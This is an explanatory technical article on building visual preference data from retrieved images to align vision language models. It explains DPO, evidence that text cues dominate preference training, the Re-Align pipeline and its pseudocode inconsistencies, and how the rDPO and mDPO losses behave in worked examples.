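# Building preference data from retrieved images to align vision language models

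## What is visual preference data, and why are text preferences not enough?

A vision language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Developers often finish training a VLM on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, with the better one labelled. Visual preference data instead keeps the answer fixed and varies the image. Training on it makes the model less likely to give a correct description of one photograph when it receives a different one. The second photograph can come from image retrieval, which searches a collection for a picture that resembles the first. *RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Re-Align, the best-known method of this kind.

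In a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts those numbers into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the image, the question and the tokens before it. The language model has already learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which, and those patterns can influence the answer more than the image does.

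A hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image does not support. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that mistakes a screwdriver on a roll of tissue paper for a toilet brush or a plunger. The model probably makes this mistake because toilet brushes appear near tissue paper far more often than screwdrivers do, both in text and in real life.

### Preference pairs and direct preference optimization

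A preference pair for that photograph would contain the image v, a question x ("What is lying on the paper roll?"), a chosen response y_w ("A screwdriver") and a rejected response y_l ("A toilet brush"). Such pairs come from several sources. For RLHF-V, a widely used set, people corrected the errors in a model's answers. For POVID, another set, researchers injected errors into good answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for text-only models, trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, that is, without a second network that scores answers. Its derivation starts from an imaginary score r(x, v, y) for how good an answer y is. The model in training gives that answer a probability πθ(y | x, v), and the reference model π0, a frozen copy of the starting model, gives it π0(y | x, v). Training should raise the average score without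 letting the model drift far from where it began:

maximize: average of r(x, v, y) − β × KL(πθ ‖ π0)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x, v) = π0(y | x, v) × exp(r(x, v, y) / β) / Z(x, v)

Z(x, v) is the sum of π0 × exp(r/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum in practice, because the number of possible answers is astronomically large. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

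r(x, v, y) = β log [π(y | x, v) / π0(y | x, v)] + β log Z(x, v)

The first term is the implicit reward: an answer earns a high one if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. The second term depends on the question and the image but not on the answer. DPO then borrows the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that y_w beats y_l is σ(r(x, v, y_w) − r(x, v, y_l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Both scores contain the same β log Z(x, v), so the subtraction removes it. What remains is the DPO loss, here for a single pair:

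L = −log σ( β log [πθ(y_w | x, v) / π0(y_w | x, v)] − β log [πθ(y_l | x, v) / π0(y_l | x, v)] )

The terms cancel only when both answers share the same question and image. When the images differ, a residual term remains, which *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes as an uncontrollable offset.

In an invented example, suppose the reference model gives "A screwdriver" a probability of 0.20 and "A toilet brush" 0.30, so the wrong answer starts out more likely. Before training, πθ equals π0, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.15. With β at 0.1, as in *Language Bias in LVLMs* (Chen and Li, 2026), the implicit rewards are 0.1 × log 1.5 = 0.041 for the chosen response and 0.1 × log 0.5 = −0.069 for the rejected one. The difference is 0.110, σ(0.110) is 0.527, and the loss falls to 0.640.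 The loss depends only on this difference, so if both probabilities had grown by the same factor, it would still be 0.693.

### How the loss can fall without the image

That arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the photograph played any part. Suppose someone removes the photograph, asks the trained model the same question, and finds probabilities of 0.28 and 0.14. The screwdriver answer is still twice as likely, so the model has learned to prefer one phrase to another, and the photograph contributes nothing to that preference.

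Feng and colleagues put this into a formula. They call the gap between the two answers the response-level margin and split it into a part that exists without the image and a part that the image adds:

log πθ(y_w | x, v) − log πθ(y_l | x, v) = Δt + Δm

Here Δt = log πθ(y_w | x) − log πθ(y_l | x), the same gap with no image in the input, and Δm is what the image adds to it. In the invented case, the margin and Δt are both log 2 = 0.693, so Δm is zero. The DPO loss depends on the margin minus the reference model's margin, which is constant for each pair. A rise in Δt therefore lowers the loss as much as an equal rise in Δm, so training doesn't favour learning from the image over learning from the text. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point about microscope slides in pathology: two answers about one slide can differ in how plausible they are given the question alone,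 so the loss can fall without the model reading the tissue.

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in real training. They trained Bunny-3B, a small VLM, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset, then repeated the training with every image removed from the pairs. On MMHalBench, a hallucination benchmark that grades answers from 0 to 6, with higher scores being better, the untuned model scored 2.11 and ordinary DPO raised this to 2.28. *mDPO* reports that the run without images did about as well as ordinary DPO, or slightly better.

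The experiment is decent evidence that the images added nothing measurable to what DPO taught, which is a problem for a method meant to tie answers to images. But it tested only one small model, and the gain at stake was only 0.17 points on a six-point scale, so it is poor evidence that text alone teaches a VLM much. Wang and colleagues also report that when a question contained a false claim about the picture, the DPO-trained Bunny often accepted the claim and answered accordingly. In other cases it made an educated guess that disregarded the image. Their own method, which adds a comparison between images, reached 2.96. It also adds a term that stops the chosen response from losing probability, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the image comparison.

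### What later work found

The 2024 result has held up fairly well, though the later evidence is of mixed quality. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (2024) compared performance on original and degraded versions of 100 images after preference training and found a gap of only 9%. The paper suggests that the model may mostly memorize text preferences. Feng and colleagues removed the key content from the images in 200 samples and compared the model's internal representations of the intact and stripped versions. The two sets largely overlapped in a model from LLaVA, a widely studied family of open VLMs, and still overlapped after DPO.

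At each stage of DPO training on RLHF-V, Chen and Li measured how much more likely the chosen response had become with and without the image in the input. The gain without the image grew faster. This is close to a direct observation of Δt driving the gains, but their version of DPO includes an extra loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, which may account for some of the effect. They saw a similar pattern in the ordinary instruction tuning before DPO, where the two gains rose almost together. DPO may therefore start from a model that already relies on text.

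In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest explanation of why text is such an easy route. They studied reward models, the separate scoring networks that DPO doesn't need. They trained these models on three preference sets, with and without the images, and measured how often each model picked the better answer in held-out pairs from the same set.

| Preference set | Accuracy with images (%) | Accuracy, no images in training or test (%) | Pairs whose chosen response is longer (%) |
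|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 85.4 | 59.8 |
| POVID | 100.0 | 99.5 | 31.5 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0 | 85.5 | 67.8 |

Removing the images lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average. A reward model that never receives an image can still distinguish the accurate description from the hallucinated one almost every time, which should be impossible unless the wording reveals which is which. Length is one cue, as the last column suggests, but when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. They traced a subtler cue in POVID, where injecting errors into good answers tends to add descriptive detail that the question didn't ask for. The reward model learns to score such detail lower, whether or not it is true.

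These habits do not transfer to other preference sets. Reward models with full access to the images averaged 91.4% accuracy on pairs from their own set and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 47.8% on one of the other sets, which is below chance. The experiment did not involve DPO, but DPO fits its implicit reward with the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same kind of pairs, so it can also learn to rely on wording that reveals the preferred response.

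*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a complementary argument about gradients, which determine the direction in which training moves each parameter. The chosen and rejected responses usually rest on much the same visual evidence, so their gradients on the vision-related parameters nearly cancel when DPO subtracts one from the other. The language-related parameters therefore receive most of the correction. This argument is not a proof, and the paper describes a companion step as heuristic, but it is plausible and fits the measurements.

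A model can rely on images when it answers even if its training images taught it little about using them, a distinction that the 2024 test blurred. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers to geometry problems, and in some runs they replaced every training diagram with a plain gray canvas. All the models then took a test with real diagrams. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.238 in accuracy from training on real diagrams and 0.125 from training on gray canvases, or 52% as much. At 7 billion parameters the share was 78%. When the researchers removed the diagrams from the test, almost all of the gain vanished for every kind of training. The models from the gray runs therefore did use the diagrams at test time, but they had not learned to do so from the training images. The same may be true of Bunny-3B,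 because success after training without images shows only that the training pairs taught little about seeing.

Ye and colleagues then changed the task but kept the learning rule. They drew coordinate plots and asked for values such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point, without naming the point, so the model could get the answer only from the plot. Accuracy on crowded held-out plots rose from 0.425 to 0.875. In a comparison at an earlier checkpoint, training on gray canvases instead produced essentially none of the gain. When they added a caption that answered the training question, nearly two thirds of the gain disappeared, even though the images were still there. The fault in the geometry runs therefore lay in using problems that a model could answer correctly without the diagram.

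### Holding the answer fixed

The corresponding change for preference data is to keep the answer fixed and vary the image. A visual preference pair compares the probability of the chosen response y_w under the original image v with its probability under a rejected image v_l, meaning any image that should make the response less likely. The text-only term πθ(y_w | x) is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so it cancels. Length and phrasing can't cause a difference because the words are identical. If the screwdriver answer is more likely under the screwdriver photograph than under another photograph, the pixels must have caused the difference.

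Re-Align and several related methods keep the text comparison and add the visual one. Each example in these dual-preference datasets holds a question, two images and two answers. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) directly compares a model trained on pairs of answers to the same image and a model trained on the same answer paired with an intact and a corrupted image. The second model did better on every metric in the comparison.

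Another remedy is to change the loss instead of adding images. Chen and Li keep the data unchanged and penalize any rise in the text-only probability of a response. They report that this cut the hallucination rate of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on MMHalBench by 27%.

The choice of rejected image also matters. Blurred, cropped or masked pictures are easy to make, but they look damaged. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* suggests that a model learns to spot simple damage within a few training steps, after which the text preferences dominate again. A real photograph has no such damage to spot. For pathology, *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* pairs each slide with a second real slide that has the opposite verified finding. This gives a very clean contrast, but it requires verified findings for every image. Retrieval instead picks a real image that looks similar to the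 original, which needs no labels but relies on the two images differing in a way that matters.

### Finding a similar image

A computer can search for similar pictures once it has turned each picture into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length known as an embedding. Vision encoders produce embeddings as a matter of course. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is a common choice, and Re-Align uses the vision encoder of the VLM itself. Pictures with related content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

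s(v1, v2) = ⟨f(v1), f(v2)⟩ / (‖f(v1)‖ × ‖f(v2)‖)

Here f(v) is the embedding of image v, the angle brackets denote the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and the double bars give a vector's length. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an inner product of 24 and lengths of 5, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the calculation is the same.

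Nearest-neighbour search finds the k stored vectors most similar to a given one. Comparing every image with every other is simple but scales poorly, because 10,000 images make about 50 million pairs. Xing and colleagues use FAISS, a software library for fast vector search, to fetch the k most similar images from the training set. Feng and colleagues use the same similarity measure to choose a masked image. They make many copies of an image, cover random patches in each, and keep the copy whose CLIP embedding is least similar to the original's. They assume that this copy's mask hides the most important content.

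Cosine similarity gives a single score for how alike two whole pictures are. Two photographs of cluttered desks may score very high whether or not both contain a screwdriver, so we cannot tell from the score whether both do.

### Four benchmarks

Xing and colleagues judge Re-Align on a range of tests, and four of them matter most for what follows.

- POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in the picture, including objects that are absent but common or likely in such a scene.
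- HallusionBench asks questions about illusions, charts and edited images, and checks whether the answers follow the picture when it conflicts with prior knowledge.
- ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice questions from school science, only some of which come with an image.
- TextVQA asks questions that require reading the text inside a picture, such as a sign or a label.

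## How does image retrieval produce a preference pair?

Re-Align turns a photograph and an instruction into a complete training example without human judgment. A strong VLM writes a good answer and then blanks out the words that depend on the picture. Next, a VLM fills in the blanks using another, similar photograph. The new text reads much like the original answer but contains details from the wrong scene, so it can serve as the rejected response. The similar photograph becomes the rejected image in the visual comparison. Xing and colleagues presented the method at EMNLP, a large language processing conference, in November 2025.

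### Images, models and cost

The pipeline starts with 11,000 images that Xing and colleagues sampled from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a public dataset for teaching VLMs to follow instructions. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, writes a question and an answer for each image. Some questions are requests to describe the whole image, and others are simple questions about its content. The answer becomes the chosen response y_w. No person ever checks it, so any mistake GPT-4o mini makes enters the data as the correct answer.

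| Component | Role in the pipeline |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct-150K | Supplies the 11,000 images, which are also the collection that the search covers |
| GPT-4o mini | Writes the questions and chosen responses, and masks the chosen responses |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Turns each image into an embedding |
| FAISS | Finds the images with the most similar embeddings |
| A VLM (the paper is inconsistent about which) | Fills the masks while looking at a retrieved image |
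| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Turns each response into an embedding, to measure how much the text has changed |

The fees for GPT-4o mini were about $90, or roughly 0.8 cents per image. Fine-tuning a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters took between 30 and 46 minutes on four GPUs. The low cost is a large part of the method's appeal. Xing and colleagues regard corrected answers as the most reliable preference data, but they argue that manual correction is too expensive to scale up. Corrupting answers or images directly is cheap, but they consider it too crude because it produces errors that a model would be unlikely to make.

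### Masking the answer

Given a short prompt, GPT-4o mini replaces words in the chosen response with a mask if they relate to the objects, attributes (such as a color) or logical relationships (such as a cup standing on a table) in the image. The result is the masked response, y_m.

The paper's diagram of the pipeline uses a photograph of a man and a dog on a beach. The appendix has a longer example that shows the effect of the masks in more detail, using a photograph of a soccer game. The instruction is to describe the image in detail. The chosen response is 108 words long and describes young people playing on a field, a girl about to kick the ball, some cars in the background and two more balls. GPT-4o mini put 12 masks into this text, and one passage became "a few ___ parked along the edge of the ___".

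The prompt doesn't limit the number of masks or define the three categories, so how much of the answer can change depends on GPT-4o mini. In the soccer description, it masked almost only nouns. It left the number of extra balls, their positions in the frame and the word "parked" unmasked, although these also describe the original photograph, so they stay in the text whatever the retrieved image shows. The rejected response therefore mixes details from both images and may be wrong about either one.

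### Retrieving similar photographs

CLIP ViT-L/14 turns all 11,000 images into embeddings. (The method calls for the vision encoder of the VLM in training. LLaVA models use a CLIP encoder of this type, so for them the difference is small.) For each original image v_i, the search computes the cosine similarity to every other image in the set and keeps the k highest scores, in order:

s(v_i, v_j1) ≥ s(v_i, v_j2) ≥ … ≥ s(v_i, v_jk)

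Here j1 is the index of the most similar image, j2 the index of the next most similar, and so on. Whoever runs the pipeline can choose the number k.

The search covers only the training images, so a photograph can be the original image in one example and the rejected image in another, and nobody has to collect a second set. But a collection of 11,000 limits how close the matches can be. A soccer game probably has several near neighbors among that many everyday photographs, but a more unusual scene may have none. The search still returns k images in that case, because the method sets no minimum similarity.

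### Filling the masks from the wrong picture

A VLM then receives the masked response and the most similar retrieved image, but not the original image. A second prompt instructs it to fill in the masked segments according to the image it receives. The prompt doesn't call for errors, but the VLM can follow it perfectly and still produce a false description of the original image, because it is describing a different one.

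This step requires the second photograph to be similar to the first. If the VLM had to complete the soccer description from a photograph of a kitchen, it could fill few of the gaps sensibly. For the rest, it would have to write something absurd or ignore the picture and guess from the surrounding words. With a photograph of another soccer game, it can fill most of the gaps sensibly, and the errors are ones a VLM might really make.

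In the soccer example, six of the 12 masks came back with different words:

| Text around the mask | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| a group of ___ | young people | young boys |
| on a ___ | field | grassy field |
| preparing for a ___ | play | kick |
| a young ___ | girl | boy |
| a few ___ parked | cars | chairs |
| two other ___ | sports balls | boys |

The VLM filled the other six gaps with the original words, such as "soccer" and "game". The changes vary widely in quality. Turning cars into chairs looks like a real hallucination, but "grassy field" may also be true of the original photograph.

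Both responses are 108 words long and share nearly all of their phrasing. This removes one of the cues that let Li and colleagues' reward models pick the better answer without an image. But the false response describes chairs as "parked" along the edge of the field, a word left over from the sentence about cars. A model given neither photograph could use this odd wording to guess which response is false.

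The gap may have caused this error. The sentence presupposes that something is parked beside the field, and the prompt doesn't let the VLM answer that nothing is. If the retrieved photograph shows no vehicles, the VLM still has to name something. An error in a rejected response can therefore come from the content of the retrieved photograph or be an invention that fits neither photograph, and a reader can't tell which from the finished text. Both kinds of error can be used as wrong answers, but only the first depends on retrieval, and the method's argument for using retrieval relies on that kind.

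### Accepting or rejecting a completion

Sometimes the retrieved image is so similar to the original that the VLM restores the original description almost word for word. Training on such a pair would push the model away from a correct answer. Re-Align therefore compares each completion with the chosen response before accepting it.

The comparison uses all-mpnet-base-v2, a freely available model that gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. Write T(y) for the embedding of a response y, and y_c(t) for the completion that the VLM produces from the t-th most similar image. Re-Align looks for the smallest t between 1 and k that satisfies

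cos( T(y_w), T(y_c(t)) ) < 0.95

It then makes the completion y_c(t) the rejected response y_l, and the photograph used to produce it, v_jt, the rejected image v_l. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between the two embeddings, so the text must change noticeably, but not by a large amount, to pass the test.

Suppose k is 10 and the completion from the most similar photograph scores 0.98 for similarity to the chosen response. Completions must score below 0.95, so the VLM fills the same gaps again using the second photograph, and the new completion scores 0.96. The third scores 0.91. Re-Align accepts the third completion, stores it with the third photograph, and does not try the other seven. If all ten completions had scored 0.95 or more, the pipeline would have dropped the original image. The finished dataset can therefore hold fewer than 11,000 examples.

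The search starts with the most similar image and works down, so the rule picks the closest photograph that still changes the description noticeably. This is a clever way around the weakness of cosine similarity between whole images, which can't show whether two pictures differ in anything that matters for the answer. Re-Align checks this with a VLM instead, by having it describe the second picture in the words of the first description.

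How well this works depends on the length of the answer. If the chosen response is "A screwdriver" and the completion is "A toilet brush", almost the whole answer has changed, so the similarity will be low. In a description of 108 words, one false noun among many correct ones may barely change the embedding. The completion could then be rejected as too similar, even though it contains the kind of small, believable error the method is meant to produce. Long descriptions probably need several changes to pass, as in the soccer example. The score also measures difference in meaning, and a completion can differ from the chosen response without being false.

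The rule has no lower limit, so a completion about something else entirely could in principle pass. This is unlikely for long descriptions, where the unmasked words fix most of the text. They constrain a short answer much less, since the mask may cover everything except an article.

### The finished record

Each accepted example has five parts. For the soccer photograph they are as follows.

| Symbol | Part | In the example |
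|---|---|---|
| x | Instruction | A request to describe the image in detail |
| v | Original image | The photograph of the soccer game |
| v_l | Retrieved image | The similar photograph that the VLM saw when it filled the masks |
| y_w | Chosen response | The description with young people, a girl, cars and two extra balls |
| y_l | Rejected response | The same description with young boys, a boy, chairs and two other boys |

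The masked text and the similarity scores are no longer needed, so the record doesn't include them. The record can be used to compare the two responses under the original image, and to compare the chosen response under each of the two images. The rDPO loss adds a term for each comparison.

Only the first of these comparisons uses the rejected response. The second measures whether the description with the girl and the cars is more likely under the original photograph than under the retrieved one, so it doesn't matter there whether the VLM wrote "chairs" or something else. A poor completion can spoil the text comparison without spoiling the image comparison, as long as the two photographs differ in what the chosen response describes. The completion still affects the image comparison indirectly, because the similarity test decides which retrieved photograph enters the record.

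### Why the masks cover segments

Xing and colleagues have GPT-4o mini mask short segments rather than whole sentences, and a VLM fills the gaps using the second photograph. They expect the finer contrast to give a clearer learning signal. They take the idea from RLHF-V, in which people corrected the faulty parts of an answer.

The arithmetic of DPO supports that expectation. A VLM writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

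log πθ(y | x, v) = Σ_i log πθ(y_i | x, v, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

The two soccer descriptions begin with the same seven words, "The scene captures a group of young". These words have the same probabilities in both responses, so their terms cancel when DPO subtracts one sum from the other. The responses first differ at the eighth word, which is "people" in one and "boys" in the other. After that, identical words no longer cancel exactly, because the text before them differs. But many of them will be about as likely in one response as in the other, so most of the difference should come from the words that changed.

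"Parked" is an exception because it is far more likely after "a few cars" than after "a few chairs", with or without a photograph. The masks can't remove this kind of difference, which depends on how well the new words fit the old ones around them. In the notation of Feng and colleagues, it belongs to Δt, the part of the margin that exists without the image.

If a VLM rewrote whole sentences, the two responses could also differ in word order, length, amount of detail and general style. DPO could then separate them by many more differences that have nothing to do with the image. Masking segments keeps most of these features constant, but it also means that errors can occur only where GPT-4o mini left a gap. In the soccer example, the pair doesn't train the model to avoid false positions or false counts, because those words are the same in both responses.

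To support the choice of segments, Xing and colleagues enlarged the training set from 11,000 to 16,000 images, and the gain of LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B on ScienceQA rose from 0.45 to 1.34 points. But both training sets used segment masks, so the comparison shows the value of more data but doesn't test whether segments are better than sentences. The larger set also provided more images to search, so the retrieved photographs may have been closer matches.

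### Where the paper contradicts itself

The paper's pseudocode conflicts with the explanation in its text, so anyone rebuilding the dataset has to choose which to follow.

The most serious conflict is over the similarity test. In the text and the diagram, a completion becomes the rejected response if its similarity to the chosen response is below 0.95, but in the pseudocode it does so if the similarity is at or above the threshold. Taken literally, the pseudocode would keep near-copies and discard completions with clear errors. Even a completion identical to the chosen response would pass. The same text would then be both the chosen and the rejected response, and the DPO loss for that pair would stay at 0.693 whatever the model learned.

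The text is almost certainly right, because this step is meant to find a wrong answer, and the text describes moving on to the next photograph when a completion is too similar. The project page by Xing and colleagues also requires a similarity below 0.95. The pseudocode sets only a minimum similarity, which could help keep the wrong answers close to the right ones, but that would need a maximum as well.

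The pseudocode also stores the wrong photograph. The loop goes through the retrieved images with a counter t, so the image that belongs with a completion is v_jt, but the line that saves the result stores v_jk, the last of the k retrieved images. Every record would then contain the least similar of the retrieved photographs, whichever one the VLM was given. Training would run without any warning, because neither of the two comparisons pairs the rejected response with the retrieved image. But the rejected images would be less similar to the originals than they should be, and the similarity test would no longer affect which photograph is used in training.

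Another difference is that the text stops at the first suitable completion, whereas the printed loop has no instruction to stop, so a later completion that passes would overwrite an earlier one. In the invented case above, the first three completions scored 0.98, 0.96 and 0.91. Suppose that the remaining seven also score below 0.95. Under the rule in the text, the record contains the third completion and the third photograph. Under the pseudocode, the first completion passes, the second passes and replaces it, and the other eight fail, so the record contains the second completion, which is nearly a copy of the chosen response, and the tenth photograph.

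These look like slips in writing up the method, and a careful reader can correct them. It is harder to tell which model fills the masks. In the overview of the method, it is "the hallucination-prone VLM", which suggests the weaker model about to be trained. In the pseudocode, it is the advanced VLM, which also writes and masks the chosen response and is GPT-4o mini in the experiments. The appendix names GPT-4o mini for the masking but refers only to "the VLMs" for the completion. The change of wording hints at a different model but doesn't identify one, and the project page is no more specific.

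The choice of which model fills the gaps affects what LLaVA learns from the rejected responses. If LLaVA fills them, it adds its own habitual errors to the details it takes from the second photograph, so training discourages mistakes that LLaVA is likely to make. GPT-4o mini would probably describe the second photograph more accurately, so more of the errors would come from real differences between the two pictures. LLaVA might seldom make some of those errors anyway.

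The choice of which model fills the gaps also affects the amount of work. For example, with k at 10, the 11,000 images could need as many as 110,000 completions. Using GPT-4o mini for these would add to the cost, but the same dataset could be used to train any model. If each model fills the gaps itself, the questions, chosen responses and masked texts can be reused, but the completions and similarity tests must be rerun for each new model.

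## How are the text and image losses combined in training?

Re-Align adds a second loss to ordinary DPO. This visual preference loss compares the chosen response under the original image with the same response under the retrieved image. Xing and colleagues define it, for a single record, as

L_vDPO = −log σ( β log [πθ(y_w | x, v) / π0(y_w | x, v)] − β log [πθ(y_w | x, v_l) / π0(y_w | x, v_l)] )

They call the combined loss rDPO, for retrieval-augmented DPO:

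L_rDPO = L_DPO + L_vDPO

The two losses have equal weight and use the same β. The visual loss has the same form as DPO but swaps the image instead of the answer. DPO's derivation requires the same image on both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't apply to the visual loss.

The formula predates Re-Align. *mDPO* used the same visual loss in 2024, and *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same unweighted sum, under the name CMDPO, a month before the first version of Re-Align. Both made their rejected images by damaging the original. Re-Align's addition is to use a retrieved photograph instead.

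For each record, the model being trained computes three log-probabilities: the chosen response with the original image, the rejected response with the original image, and the chosen response with the retrieved image. Ordinary DPO needs only the first two. The reference model computes the same three quantities, and since it is frozen, a developer can compute them once before training starts. Neither loss uses the rejected response with the retrieved image.

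### What each loss raises and lowers

Write m_t for the margin in the text loss and m_v for the margin in the visual loss, meaning the difference inside σ in each case. A step of training on rDPO moves the parameters in this direction:

β σ(−m_t) × [∇ log πθ(y_w | x, v) − ∇ log πθ(y_l | x, v)]
+ β σ(−m_v) × [∇ log πθ(y_w | x, v) − ∇ log πθ(y_w | x, v_l)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, here the direction that raises a log-probability fastest. The step raises a log-probability whose gradient has a plus sign and lowers one whose gradient has a minus sign.

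| Response and image | Text loss | Visual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, original image | Up | Up |
| Rejected response, original image | Down | No direct effect |
| Chosen response, retrieved image | No direct effect | Down |
| Rejected response, retrieved image | No direct effect | No direct effect |

At the start of training, both margins are zero and σ(0) is 0.5. The terms that raise the probability of the chosen response therefore have a total weight of β, and each of the two terms that lower a probability has a weight of β/2. As a margin m grows, σ(−m) shrinks, and the record has less influence on later steps.

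The visual loss compares the same description paired with two photographs, the original and the retrieved one. In the soccer description, the words "The scene captures" are about as likely with either photograph, so the upward and downward pushes on their probabilities nearly cancel. The same happens with "soccer" if both photographs show a soccer game. Most of the remaining push comes from words such as "cars", which fit the original photograph but may not fit the retrieved one. The visual loss doesn't need masks to single out these words, because a word affects it only to the extent that the word's probability depends on the photograph.

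### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 with the original image and −46 with the retrieved image. The response is already more likely with the original image. The table shows this starting point and three invented outcomes of training.

| | Start | Images better separated | Blind to the image | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
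| Log-probability, original image | −40 | −38 | −43 | −45 |
| Log-probability, retrieved image | −46 | −50 | −43 | −57 |
| Implicit reward, original image | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward, retrieved image | 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Visual preference loss | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.44 |

In the second column of figures, training has worked as intended, making the response more likely with its own photograph and less likely with the other. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, which gives a margin of 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is 0.646, the loss is −log 0.646, or 0.44.

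In the second outcome, the model ignores the image and gives the response a log-probability of −43 with either picture. Its loss of 1.04 is higher than the starting value because the reference model distinguished between the two pictures and this model doesn't. The ordinary DPO loss doesn't penalize ignoring the image, which is the main argument for adding the visual loss.

But the penalty depends on the reference model, because the margin is β times the growth in the gap between the two log-probabilities. The gap was 6 at the start and 12 after successful training, so the margin is 0.1 × (12 − 6) = 0.6. If the reference model had been blind, with −43 under both images, a model that stayed blind would keep a loss of 0.69. If the reference model had favored the retrieved image, with −40 under it and −46 under the original, a blind model would have a loss of 0.44. A low visual loss therefore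 shows that the model separates the images better than it did before training, but it may still separate them poorly.

### How the chosen response can become less likely

The last outcome in the table has the same loss as the successful one, but the chosen response has become about 150 times less likely with its own photograph, as its log-probability has dropped from −40 to −45. The loss still falls because the response's log-probability with the retrieved photograph has dropped by even more.

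The text loss doesn't prevent this either. Suppose the rejected response starts at −41 with the original image. In the successful run it falls to −43, so the text margin is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. In the other run it falls to −50, so the margin is −0.5 − (−0.9) = 0.4. Both runs have a text loss of 0.51 and an rDPO loss of 0.95, down from 1.39, so a developer can't tell them apart from the loss alone.

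*mDPO* reports the same effect in actual training, where the chosen response often becomes less likely during DPO on VLMs even as the margin grows. This is harmful because the chosen responses are usually good answers, and the probability they lose goes to other responses that nobody has checked.

This can happen even though both losses push up the log-probability of the chosen response. The same parameters produce all the log-probabilities, so lowering one can lower another. The chosen response has the same text with the retrieved image as with the original, and the two images are similar, so the two gradients will point in much the same direction. The gradient for the retrieved image will often be larger too, because a less likely word generally produces a larger gradient.

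The visual loss alone can lower the log-probability of the response with both images while widening the gap between them. If the gradient for the original image has length 1, the gradient for the retrieved image has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8, their inner product is 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A small training step moves the parameters along the first gradient minus the second. This changes the log-probability with the original image in proportion to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and with the retrieved image in proportion to 1.6 − 4 = −2.4, so the gap grows in proportion to 1.8. A closely matched photograph makes such overlap between gradients more likely, so retrieval may be more prone to this effect than a method that uses an unrelated picture.

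In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues propose an explanation for where the lost probability goes. They study how ordinary DPO handles "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. Such a response adds almost nothing to the loss, but they argue that its gradient can remain large and point in an unhelpful direction. Training then shifts probability towards whichever response is already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. The model becomes overconfident and its answers less varied.

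DPO partly protects against this because the factor σ(−m) shrinks as the margin grows. Zhang and colleagues write the factor as 1 − a, where a = σ(m), and consider the protection too weak when a is between about 0.8 and 0.99. With β at 0.1, a reaches 0.8 when the gap between the log-probabilities has grown by about 14, and 0.99 when it has grown by about 46. Over a response of 140 tokens, a growth of 14 is only 0.1 per token. If a retrieved photograph is easy to tell from the original, the value of a could enter that range early and stay there for much of the training. Their analysis covers rejected responses rather than rejected images, but the visual loss contains the same factor.

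To address this, they multiply the rejected response's term by a weight that approaches zero as the response's average log-probability per token drops below a chosen floor. Training then stops lowering the probability of responses that are already unlikely enough. A developer could apply the same weight to the retrieved image's term in the visual loss, but this would still not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely.

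### The anchor term in mDPO

*mDPO* tackles the problem from the other side, with a third loss that applies only to the chosen response and its own image:

L_anchor = −log σ( β log [πθ(y_w | x, v) / π0(y_w | x, v)] − δ )

The number δ is the anchor, the value that the implicit reward should exceed. By default it is zero, so the loss is lower when the response has become more likely than it was at the start. The full objective is the sum of three losses, again without weights:

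L_mDPO = L_DPO + L_vDPO + L_anchor

Here L_vDPO has the same form as in Re-Align, and the rejected image is a randomly cropped copy of the original. rDPO is this objective without the anchor.

In the worked example, the anchor loss is 0.60 for the run in which the chosen response rose to −38 and 0.97 for the run in which it fell to −45. Adding the other two losses gives totals of 1.55 and 1.92, so the total loss now distinguishes the two runs. But the starting total was 2.08, so the bad run still lowers the loss. The paper describes the anchor as forcing the reward to be positive, which is too strong because the other losses can outweigh it.

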